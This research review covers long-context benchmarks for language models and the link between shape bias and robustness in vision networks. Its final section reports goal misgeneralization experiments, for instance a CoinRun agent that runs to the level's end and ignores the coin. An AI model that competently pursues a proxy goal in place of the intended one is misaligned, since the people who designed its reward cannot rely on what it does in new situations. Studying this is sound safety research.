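An *aggregation task* has an answer, such as a count or a comparison, that depends on many or all entries of a long text. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds such tasks from collections of short texts with known labels, such as phone messages marked as spam or genuine. The model gets each message with a date and user number, but without its label. A text of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,100 messages. The model may have to say how many are spam, which of two users has more spam, or in which month spam first outnumbered genuine messages.

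Each message is easy to classify, and Bertsch and colleagues removed the few entries that two fairly weak models both got wrong. Supplying the correct labels raised four models' scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lies in picking out the relevant entries and combining them.

The score for a count is 0.75 raised to the power of its error, so a model that is off by one scores 0.75 and one that is off by five scores 0.24. A sample large enough to show which kind of message is more common is therefore of little use for counting. If 60% of the 2,100 messages are spam, an estimate based on a random tenth of them will typically be off by about 70 and score almost nothing.

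The second half of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play the game Dungeons & Dragons. Fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and the questions ask for facts such as the number of rolls in an episode. Models could not answer from memory. When three models were given only the episode number, the best of their nine attempts got 6 of 100 questions right.

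| | Messages and similar, 8K tokens | 32K | 128K | One episode, 55K | Three episodes, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Every model gets worse as the text gets longer. All four date from 2025, so the best models now would probably score higher.

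Some of the decline comes from models that never give an answer. On message collections of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning in 45% of cases. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length, and its responses to the rest often described them as impossible or impractical. It answered 53% of its attempted questions correctly, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5.2's low total therefore reflects how few questions it attempted as much as how well it counts. A model that writes down a label for every entry also needs more output as the text grows, so an output limit can lower its score even if it makes no mistakes.

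### Checking a backstory against a novel

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where the parts of a text matter together, whereas in a count each entry contributes separately. The model gets an invented backstory for a character in a novel and has to determine whether it is consistent with the book. Language models wrote the backstories, and four people who knew the books well labelled 795 of them, covering 13 books.

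Some contradictions can be found by checking a single sentence of the novel. One backstory says Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, was born in London, while the novel introduces him as born in Cambridge. Other contradictions depend on the whole story. In a backstory for Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, he goes to India and studies a medical text that makes him an expert on poisons. The annotators called this a contradiction because Faria never shows such expertise in the story. A reader can confirm that only by going through everything he says and does.

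Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items need evidence from more than one part of the book. That figure includes every consistent backstory, which is reasonable because a reader has to rule out a conflict anywhere in the book. Among the contradictory backstories alone, the share is 74%.

The scores are F1, averaged over the answers "consistent" and "contradictory". F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the eight models on the full set, with 65.1. People scored 81.7 on a sample of 100 items. The gap was wider when Yu and colleagues also checked the reasoning. On that sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer for 69% of the items but supported it with valid reasoning for only 43%. People gave the right answer with valid reasoning for 79%.

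However, Gemini scored 65.1 without the book, using only what it remembered of the novels and its sense of what was plausible. Giving it about 20,000 tokens of excerpts, chosen for their similarity to the backstory, lowered its score to 60.7. The main experiments are good evidence that memory and excerpts were not enough for these models. But they never gave a model a whole novel, so they do not measure how well a model integrates a book it has just read.

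### Questions that need one passage or the whole document

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares local and global questions across many kinds of task. It has 1,500 questions about real English and Chinese documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Of its 25 tasks, 14 have *full* dependence, meaning that the answer combines evidence from distant parts of the document. The other 11 have *partial* dependence and rely mainly on one passage. For example, one task is to put events from the whole text in order, and its paired task is to order the events in a single passage.

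The main models that Chen and colleagues compared scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on the full tasks than on the partial ones. This gap is only a rough measure of how much the need for integration lowers scores, because the two versions can differ in other ways too. In document sorting, for example, the full version requires the exact proportion in every category, while the partial version gives credit for each correct member of one category.

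Length made little difference to the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 on texts of 8,000 tokens and 71.8 on texts of 256,000. On the message collections of Bertsch and colleagues, the same model fell from 88.1 at 8,000 tokens to 25.1 at 128,000, partly because it reached its output limit. Longer message collections also require more work. One that is 16 times as long has about 16 times as many entries to classify, while a question about a longer report may still depend on only a few facts.

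The way Chen and colleagues made the questions may also have limited their difficulty. Five language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted the questions and answers, and people then checked and corrected them. This seems to have kept the answers accurate, since 97.3% of the 300 audited were fully correct. But models may rarely draft long-document questions that they could not answer themselves.

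### Reading selectively and keeping notes

Belcak and colleagues asked whether a model needs a long context window. They stored each long text as a file and let the model explore it with ordinary commands, such as searching for a word or displaying a few lines. In one case, the model had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence and used the result to choose a 36-line passage to read.

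When the record of searches and passages grew too long, the model wrote notes and started again with only the task and those notes. Belcak and colleagues call this *compaction*. The tightest setting triggered it at 12,000 tokens and capped the context at 16,000. The most useful notes restated the task, recorded the current plan, and kept only the facts needed for the remaining work, rather than giving a balanced summary.

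The table compares the runs that Belcak and colleagues describe as receiving the whole text with the selective runs, at the tightest setting they tried. All figures are percentages.

| | Opus 4.5: whole text, selective | GPT-5.6 Sol: whole text, selective |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied documents) | 68.0, 67.6 | 70.8, 72.6 |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1, 79.3 | 79.3, 82.7 |
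| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0, 84.0 | 82.0, 83.0 |
| Original needle task | 60.0, 100.0 | 80.0, 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5, 95.7 | 65.5, 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (32 scattered numbers) | 65.1, 81.2 | 76.6, 81.2 |
| BABILong (simple facts hidden in books) | 67.1, 92.0 | 70.7, 94.0 |

The results range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40. Belcak and colleagues plotted the total length of the model's working record on two benchmarks, and it mostly stayed in the same range as documents grew longer. They conclude that the questions require little of the text, however long it is.

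The largest gains probably reflect the limits of the comparison runs more than the benefits of selective reading. BABILong has equal numbers of questions at five lengths, from 64,000 to a million tokens, so its texts should average at least 250,000 tokens. According to the published token counts, the "whole text" runs used only about 130,000 per question, so much of the text evidently never reached the models. All the RULER texts and the longest needle texts were too long for Opus 4.5.

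The one small loss is also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have read selectively in both of its LongBench v2 runs, which seem to have differed only in whether the model condensed its notes. The two runs used almost the same numbers of tokens, including large amounts of repeated input, which is typical of a model working in many steps. The whole-text runs on the other six benchmarks had no repeated input.

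AA-LCR, LOONG and Counting-Stars appear to give fairer comparisons. By reading selectively, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 1 to 5 points on these three tests, and Opus 4.5 gained 9 to 19. On LOONG, though, Opus wrote roughly 200 tokens per question when it had the whole text and roughly 4,000 when it read selectively, so some of its gain may come from reasoning in writing rather than from selective reading. That cannot explain its 16-point gain on Counting-Stars, where it wrote less when reading selectively. The evidence supports the claim that these models lose little by reading selectively on tests like these, but it does not establish that a long context generally makes them worse.

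Selective reading also depends on knowing what to look for. Banerjee and colleagues tested a simpler form of it, in which a program ranks the lines of a text by their similarity to the question and passes on only the top ones. For NoLiMa questions that needed an extra inference, such as the one about brandade, the program had to pass on 1,900 characters of a 10,000-character text to be sure of including all the evidence, and more than 202,000 characters of a million-character text. That is about a fifth in both cases, so here the amount of reading grew in proportion to length. The models in the study by Belcak and colleagues had an advantage over this program because they could try new search terms after each result.

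Questions that need several facts are harder still for similarity search. In a collection of 609 news articles, the ten best-matching passages contained at least one required fact for 82% of questions, but all the required facts for only 19%.

Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse on the *Critical Role* transcripts when it read selectively than when it received the full text. With a keyword search tool, the ability to run programs, and a limit of five steps, it scored 16.2 points lower on one episode and 17.7 points lower on two. Five steps are very few for finding dozens of dice rolls in a rambling conversation, so a better search procedure might close the gap. But these transcripts are harder to read selectively than most of the seven benchmarks, because they contain many relevant lines and players can mention a roll in many ways.

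### How much to read, to hold and to compare

A long-document task places three separate demands on a person or model: how much of the text they must read, how much they must hold in memory at once, and how many parts they must compare.

| Task | Read | Hold at once | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sentence that shares the question's words | One sentence, after a search | That sentence | Nothing |
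| Count a word | Everything | One running total | Nothing |
| Find the longest run of words in alphabetical order | Everything | The current run and the best so far | Each word with the next |
| Check a backstory against a novel | Everything that bears on the character | The backstory and the evidence so far | Each passage with the backstory, and some with each other |
| Find all contradictory pairs of statements | Everything | At least two statements at a time | Potentially every pair |

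Counting how often a word appears depends on the whole text, but a reader with almost no memory can do it by going through once and adding one at each occurrence. A model can also run a search command that scans the whole text and returns the count, without reading any of the text itself. This helps explain how selective readers could score 96% on RULER, which includes finding the most common words.

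Jain and Velingker isolated the effect of having to read a whole text by using lists of about 26,000 random strings of letters. Each list contained one run of five in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time when asked to find a run of five, but only 23% of the time when asked for the *longest* run, which was also a run of five. A model can stop when it finds a run of five, but it has to check the whole list to be sure that a run is the longest. Neither task requires remembering much. The main cause of failure was the limit of 16,000 output tokens. GPT-5.4 did better with a higher limit, but it never did as well at finding the longest run as at finding a run of five.

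Another version added eight decoys, each a run of five with two neighbouring words swapped. Opus's score fell from 97% to 1% when the decoys were scattered through the list, but was 98% when the same kind of decoys were placed next to the correct run. Opus could evidently reject a near miss once it had found the right part of the list, but could not check candidates throughout the list within its limit.

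The number of comparisons can grow much faster than the text. A document with 500 statements has 124,750 pairs to compare, and one with 5,000 has about 12.5 million. A reader with a short context window can still check them all. With room for two passages of 10,000 tokens, it could divide a million-token text into 100 passages and load every pair. That takes 4,950 rounds and 99 million tokens of reading, 99 times the length of the text. Belcak and colleagues point out that, in the theory of computation, anything computable can be computed by taking in a bounded amount at a time. That result doesn't limit the number of steps.

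Notes save rereading only if the reader can tell what will matter later. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a long series of coin tosses. Notes of a fixed size eventually lose some of the results, so the reader may be unable to answer a later question about one particular toss. Belcak and colleagues instead keep a full record outside the context and search it when needed. This works well for a question about a single toss, but to find contradictions, the reader would have to search the record again for every statement, without knowing in advance which ones conflict.

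A good reader could collect all the statements about one person and compare only those, instead of comparing every pair. But some contradictions are between statements that share few words, like "Stuart has been vegan for years" and "he finished his brandade". Others involve more than two statements. If Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Clara and Clara is older than Anna, any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

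LongBench Pro includes a task of this kind, in which models must find contradictory segments anywhere in a document. Chen and colleagues group it with finding rule violations and spelling errors. Models averaged less than 49 on this group and more than 80 on finding passages and putting events in order. The groups use different scoring rules, so the comparison is only a rough sign that checking consistency is harder.

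The best-known result for recursive reading on a pairwise task is more encouraging. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab let a model write programs that split a long text, pass the pieces to fresh copies of the model and combine their answers. They adapted one of Oolong's datasets into a task of listing every pair of users who met some condition, such as both having asked at least one question about a number or a place. On texts of 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 had an F1 score below 0.1% by itself and 58% with recursive reading.

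This shows that a model can produce a very long list of pairs without holding the whole text in its context. However, the conditions concern each user separately. Once the model has classified each user's questions, a program can form the pairs without further reading, so the number of judgements that need a language model grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Contradictions are harder to divide up because whether two statements conflict depends on both of them, and labelling each statement separately is not guaranteed to reveal the conflict.

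## Whether these scores predict robustness to new data

Lotfi and colleagues' maze experiments showed that a model can pass a test of global integration and still fail on harder versions of the same task. High scores and OOD robustness could still go together in most models. Researchers have tested this by correlating the two across many models, and by training models to rely less on local cues and checking whether they become more robust.

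### Four correlations with the Configural Shape Score

The best evidence in favour comes from Doshi and colleagues, who gave their 86 vision models four further tests:

- *Noise robustness* is accuracy on photographs with added noise. The test uses ten categories of object and five kinds of noise at several strengths.
- *Foreground reliance* is how much a model's answer depends on the object instead of its background. The test uses ImageNet-9, a dataset that separates objects from their backgrounds and recombines them.
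- *Phase dependence* treats an image as a sum of waves. The phase of a wave is the position of its peaks, and the phases largely determine where the edges in the image fall. The test swaps phases between images and measures how well the model still recognises objects from them.
- *Critical-band masking* adds noise at one level of detail at a time, from coarse to fine, and records which levels stop the model from recognising objects. For people, the harmful noise lies in a band about one octave wide, meaning that its finest detail is twice as fine as its coarsest. Networks usually have wider bands.

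The table shows how strongly each result correlated with CSS, the joint score on object anagrams, and with shape bias in its corrected form.

| Test | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Noise robustness | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Foreground reliance | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Phase dependence | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Critical-band masking | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Only the first is a standard test of OOD robustness. Foreground reliance is closely related, because a model that depends on the background will fail when the background changes. The last two describe how a model processes images, so they mainly show that CSS agrees with other laboratory measures. The direction of the last correlation is unclear. Doshi and colleagues describe CSS as positively correlated with bandwidth, which would literally mean that high-scoring models have wider, less human-like bands. But they present the result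 as favourable, so narrow bands presumably score high on their scale.

CSS did better than shape bias on all four tests. Because the two measures correlate with each other at 0.64, I used a *partial correlation*, which removes what two measures share with a third, to separate their contributions. Calculated from the published figures, the partial correlation with noise robustness is 0.69 for CSS when shape bias is held constant, and only 0.23 for shape bias when CSS is held constant.

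Doshi and colleagues report no control for architecture, training data or ordinary accuracy, so something other than CSS could still explain the correlation of 0.81 with noise robustness. A single confounder could explain the whole correlation only if its own correlations with CSS and with noise robustness multiplied to 0.81, for example if both were 0.9. Ordinary accuracy alone probably isn't correlated that strongly with CSS, because ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet but score very differently on the anagrams. Several confounders together could more easily explain the correlation.

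Many of the 86 models are different sizes of the same network, or the same network with slightly different training, so their results are not independent. The significance tests that favour CSS over shape bias treat every model as independent and therefore overstate the certainty of the comparison.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, held architecture constant by testing 48 ResNet-50 models that differ only in training. None was trained on images outside ImageNet. The methods included training on stylized images, training against adversarial attacks, learning without labels, modern training recipes and many kinds of *augmentation* (adding altered copies of the training images).

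Gavrikov and Keuper tested four kinds of generalization: accuracy on ImageNet and two close variants of its test set; accuracy on unusually difficult photographs and on images corrupted by noise, blur, bad weather and the like; recognition of objects in sketches, cartoons and other styles; and resistance to adversarial attacks. They compared the results with each network's shape bias, its critical band, and how well it recognised images reduced to their coarse or fine detail. None of these measures explained all four kinds of generalization.

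Five of the 48 networks show why shape bias did not:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Corrupted images | Sketches | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Modern recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 28.4% | 39.9% |
| Two strong augmentations combined | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
| Stylized images only | 81% | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |
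| Strongest adversarial training | 72% | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% | 52.6% |

The second and third networks did better than the original on every test of unfamiliar images in the table, though one has a lower shape bias than the original and the other a much higher one. The network trained only on stylized images has the highest shape bias of all 48. It did better than the original on sketches, slightly worse on corrupted images and worse under adversarial attack.

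The clearest pattern was that networks with higher shape bias had lower ordinary accuracy. Other patterns depended on the type of training. For example, among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% resisted attacks best, and raising the bias further made them less resistant.

Networks that could recognise some images from fine detail alone also tended to generalize better, except under adversarial attack. Images reduced to fine detail look like noise to people, and even the best network recognised only about 9% of them. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the test sets may share some shortcuts, but the result suggests that fine-grained cues can still be robust.

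They did not test CSS, so their study does not contradict the correlation of 0.81, but it makes the correlation of 0.83 with critical-band masking less useful as evidence about robustness. In their own version of the masking test, networks with narrower bands tended to be more accurate on ordinary and corrupted images but less resistant to attacks, with many exceptions. In the original version, which uses 16 categories and far fewer images, they found no reasonable correlation with generalization except among adversarially trained networks. Doshi and colleagues also used 16 categories and about 1,000 images.

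Adversarial training also offers a partial test of whether CSS tracks robustness within one architecture. Doshi and colleagues found that training ResNet-50s against stronger attacks barely changed their CSS. In comparable networks studied by Gavrikov and Keuper, accuracy under attack rose from 19% without adversarial training to 66% at best, while accuracy on corrupted images fell from 41% to 29% at the strongest setting. If the two sets of networks behave alike, OOD robustness can rise or fall substantially while CSS barely changes.

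### How pooling can create a correlation

Benchmark scores can correlate strongly with robustness across many kinds of model even if they don't correlate within any one kind. Suppose we compare older convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with newer transformers trained on web images. If the transformers generally score higher on both measures, pooling the two groups can produce a correlation that neither group shows separately.

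| Model | CSS | Accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 40% |
| A2 | 10% | 50% |
| A3 | 30% | 40% |
| A4 | 30% | 50% |
| B1 | 50% | 60% |
| B2 | 50% | 70% |
| B3 | 70% | 60% |
| B4 | 70% | 70% |

Within family A, the models with a CSS of 10% average 45% on noisy images, and so do those with a CSS of 30%. The correlation between the two scores is exactly zero in family A and in family B. Across all eight models it is 0.80, because family B scores higher on both tests. CSS is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing among these eight models, but these results give no reason to expect that raising a family A model's CSS from 10% to 30% would improve its score on noisy images.

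The relationship between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy depends on which models are tested. In *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023) tested 624 models of many designs and found that shape bias rose with accuracy (correlation 0.45). Among the 48 ResNet-50s, shape bias fell as accuracy rose. Both results can be correct, since newer designs and better training may improve accuracy and shape bias together, while methods that force one fixed network to ignore texture take away a cue that helps on ImageNet. The correlation also varied between model families in the larger study, from 0.78 for ResNeXt, a type of convolutional network, to a statistically insignificant 0.22 for standard vision transformers.

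Three confounders seem especially important for CSS. Architecture may affect both scores, because transformers can relate distant parts of an image in every layer and may also resist noise for unrelated reasons. Training data affect both scores even more directly. A large collection of web images contains many paintings, which should help with anagrams, and many poor-quality pictures, which should help with noise. Finally, a model with higher overall accuracy has an advantage on noisy images unless the score is adjusted for its accuracy on clean ones.

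### Training networks to use shape

Training experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one thing and measure the effect. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet categories. Some networks also learned from *edge maps*, black-and-white outlines with no texture, and some from stylized photographs or stylized edge maps. All the networks scored about 87% on ordinary photographs, so differences in ordinary accuracy cannot explain the results.

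The middle columns count answers on 100 images whose shape and texture disagree. The last column is average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
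| Edge maps and stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. When photographs were cut into a 4×4 grid and the patches shuffled, the edge-trained network named only 28% of the objects, compared with 67% for the ordinary network. It was more sensitive to both shape and layout, but neither made it more robust.

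Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylized images help because they vary the appearance of the training data, with the increase in shape bias as a by-product. The comparison between edge maps and ordinary training supports this conclusion well. The broader claim that shape bias and robustness are unrelated depends partly on how shape bias is measured. Across the six networks, corruption accuracy has almost no correlation with the number of shape answers (about −0.04) but a correlation of about 0.4 with the usual shape-bias ratio. Six networks are too few to put much weight on either figure.

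They also took the ordinary network and retrained only the settings that rescale its internal signals, using images with the corruption being tested. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. This shows that the network already had features that could survive blur but gave them too little weight. The method isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing the corruption in advance. Still, a model that fails on unfamiliar data or prefers texture may have the relevant ability.

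*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) found a trade-off in a larger comparison of training images. It tested ResNet-50s, each trained with one of 39 augmentations, on 17 sets of altered images. Networks with higher shape bias usually did better on the five sets that changed the images' style and worse on the twelve that added noise, blur and similar damage. Part of the gain on style is automatic, because one of the five sets contains the same cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias.

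The augmentations that helped most overall were darkening the image, distorting it with a grid and shifting it sideways. Golpayegani and colleagues suggest that these helped because ImageNet photographs cover too narrow a range of lighting and angles and usually show the object in the centre. Every augmented training set was also twice the size of the original, so some of the improvement over the unaugmented network may come from longer training.

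### Weakening a local cue early in training

A network may also rely on a local cue because that cue was reliable when the network first learned the task. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this with small photographs from ten categories. They assigned a texture to each category and blended one texture into each photograph. In training, the texture matched the object's category with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.10, the texture gives no information about the object's category, and at *p* = 1 it always identifies the category.

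The test images combined each object with another category's texture. After early training with *p* = 0.10, two kinds of convolutional network named the object in 30.5% of these images on average and followed the texture in 6.8%. With *p* = 0.75, they named the object in 8.8% and followed the texture in 74.7%. Lowering image quality did not help if the texture still matched the object every time, and the networks then never named the object.

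The benefit disappeared quickly when the networks were later trained on images with a highly predictive texture. After one pass through the new training data, the networks from the *p* = 0.10 group named the object in only 4.7% of conflicting images, and after 48 passes they never did. A good result on a test for local shortcuts therefore applies only to the model as tested, because further training can undo the benefit.

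In another experiment, Park and colleagues kept pretrained networks fixed and trained only a final classifier on their outputs. Accuracy on conflicting images was 57% when texture was uninformative during training and 11% when it always matched the object. The fixed networks gave both classifiers information about the object, but the one trained with matching textures learned not to use it.

These experiments give good evidence that making a local cue less reliable in training protects a network when that cue fails. They do not show that it improves performance on other unfamiliar data, because the test changed only the cue that the researchers had manipulated in training.

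### Needle scores and realistic documents

For language models, the usual question is whether scores on artificial tests predict performance on realistic documents. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial and realistic tasks in 35 models, with inputs of about 130,000 tokens, using rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. The original needle task had a correlation of no more than 0.8 with any kind of realistic task. For the average score on RULER, the harder collection of artificial tasks, the correlations were all below 0.85.

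Those figures would be high in many fields, but these models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. Across such a range, almost any two tests of ability should agree to some extent. Individual models show how large the disagreements can be:

| Model | Original needle task | Questions with retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
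| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Four of these models have perfect needle scores, but only GPT-4o can still cite its sources reasonably well. Gemini 1.5 Pro has by far the lowest needle score but ranks passages best. Yen and colleagues found that most models were either nearly perfect or close to zero on the needle task, so it cannot rank the models that have the same score.

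Needle tasks with similar-looking decoys separated the models more and better predicted performance on realistic tasks. The best predictors were questions paired with search results, where many passages concern the right subject but only one or two contain the answer. These questions are still fairly local, since they do not require a model to use the whole text. Their advantage seems to come from realistic distractions. Yen and colleagues also found that such retrieval tasks predicted some other abilities poorly, including learning a new task from many examples in the prompt, and no single score predicted performance on all long-document tasks.

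Later studies found similar problems. *CoPE* (2026) compares ways of encoding position. Every method was nearly perfect on two needle tasks with texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, even though the methods differed greatly on realistic tasks. Accuracy on an artificial number-finding task stayed near 35% from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so the task was hardly sensitive to length.

A perfect needle score also doesn't show that a model can complete a task once it has found the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes tests in mathematics, question answering and programming that put all the evidence at the start of the input, where it should be easiest to find. Five models did substantially worse as the input grew, even when they could reproduce the evidence word for word.

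Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, report a much stronger relationship. Across 11 open models, scores on their own needle task had a rank correlation of 0.95 with average scores on three realistic benchmarks. But their needle is a question, often a mathematics problem, that the model must find and then solve. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored only 37% on the task. The task therefore measures problem-solving as well as retrieval, and realistic tasks require both.

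Their other results do not suggest that tests requiring more integration predict better. Scores on combining information from several documents correlated with the realistic average at 0.91, and scores on reasoning about which documents contained which items correlated at 0.77. The artificial half of OOLONG, Bertsch and colleagues' aggregation benchmark, correlated at only 0.17. With 11 models, however, the 95% interval around that last figure is roughly −0.5 to 0.7. Counting over long texts may also be so hard for models of this size that their scores bunch near the bottom, as needle scores do near the top.

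### Practice on artificial retrieval

A test that ranks models poorly may still be useful for training them. *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* (Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) trained models to look up numbers in artificial lists of keys and values. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 10.5% on questions about 20 documents when the answer was in the tenth, and its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The training transferred to real text, though both tasks depend on finding one item among many.

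Xiao and colleagues tested transfer to a wider range of tasks. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 artificial problems that involved retrieval, decoys, combining information, logical relations and calculation. Its average score on six long-document benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%, and each benchmark score improved by 5 to 12 points. The model was trained on inputs of at most 24,000 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 128,000, so the improvement extended to longer texts.

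The mixture of skills explains only part of that gain. The same model, trained separately on three existing collections of long-document problems, averaged 45.8%, 50.7% and 51.3%, and the best of these results accounts for 5.0 of the 7.7 points. Leaving out the problems that combined several documents made the model worse than the untrained one on two realistic benchmarks, which suggests that practice at integration matters. That comparison needs some caution because it lists the full method's gain on the Loogle benchmark as 13.3 points, while the main results list it as 8.3.

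These before-and-after comparisons are better evidence that the training helps than correlations are, because the same model improves. But they only cover questions about long documents, so they don't show whether the training would help with other kinds of unfamiliar data.

### A study that would settle the question

For images, the missing study would vary CSS while keeping other influences as constant as possible:

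1. Train many networks with one architecture and one set of images, varying things that are likely to change CSS. Position encoding is a good candidate, given how much better ViT-B/16 scored with rotary encoding.
2. Choose the tests of OOD robustness in advance. They should include new cameras and places, unusual viewpoints, sketches and several kinds of corruption, and none should reuse the anagram method.
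3. Check whether CSS improves predictions of robustness that already take ordinary accuracy into account.
4. Repeat this with other architectures and larger training sets, and calculate the correlations within each group before pooling them.
5. Train some networks directly on anagrams and others for equally long on ordinary extra images, then compare their robustness.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation within a group, the study would need about 29 networks if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. A first step that takes little compute would be to run the 1,440 newer anagram pairs through the 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper have released. The scores might span too narrow a range to reveal much, though, because an ordinary ResNet-50 solves few of the original pairs.

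If CSS predicted robustness within each group, and training that raised CSS also raised robustness, there would be a good case for training models to do well on such tests. If the correlation appeared only when the groups were pooled, CSS could still help people choose among existing models, but raising a model's CSS would not be a promising way to make it more robust.

Researchers could run a similar study on long documents by asking each model the same questions twice, once with only the relevant passages and once with the whole text. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the extra text hurts, separately from how well the model answers questions in general. They could then check whether needle or aggregation scores predict that difference among models that score similarly with only the relevant passages.

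## Tests of which goal a reinforcement-learning agent has learned

A model that does badly on unfamiliar data may have lost an ability, or it may still have the ability but use it for the wrong purpose. The difference matters most in *reinforcement learning*, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and takes an action. Some outcomes earn a numerical *reward*, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward, or *return*. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

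The reward shapes the policy during training but is not part of it. The policy may therefore pursue a *proxy goal*, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in some new situations. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the policy competently pursues the proxy goal in those new situations.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right end. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the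 obstacles and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level, just as shapes and corner positions predicted the same labels for Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons. Only a test that separates the two rules can show which one the agent learned. Another of the experiments is almost exactly a cue-conflict test. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape.

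An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the CoinRun result needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and found that their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. The coin evidently had little or perhaps no influence on the agent.

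Even with the coin ruled out, the agent could have learned any of several proxies, because the training levels also ended in a wall. Langosco and colleagues made this wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. The training method also produces a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different proxies from the same rewards.

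Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough. But these amounts do not carry over to other games. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near one corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region.

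### Misdirected competence and incompetence

Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for a wrong one. In training, a partner that knows the order is sometimes present and may disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

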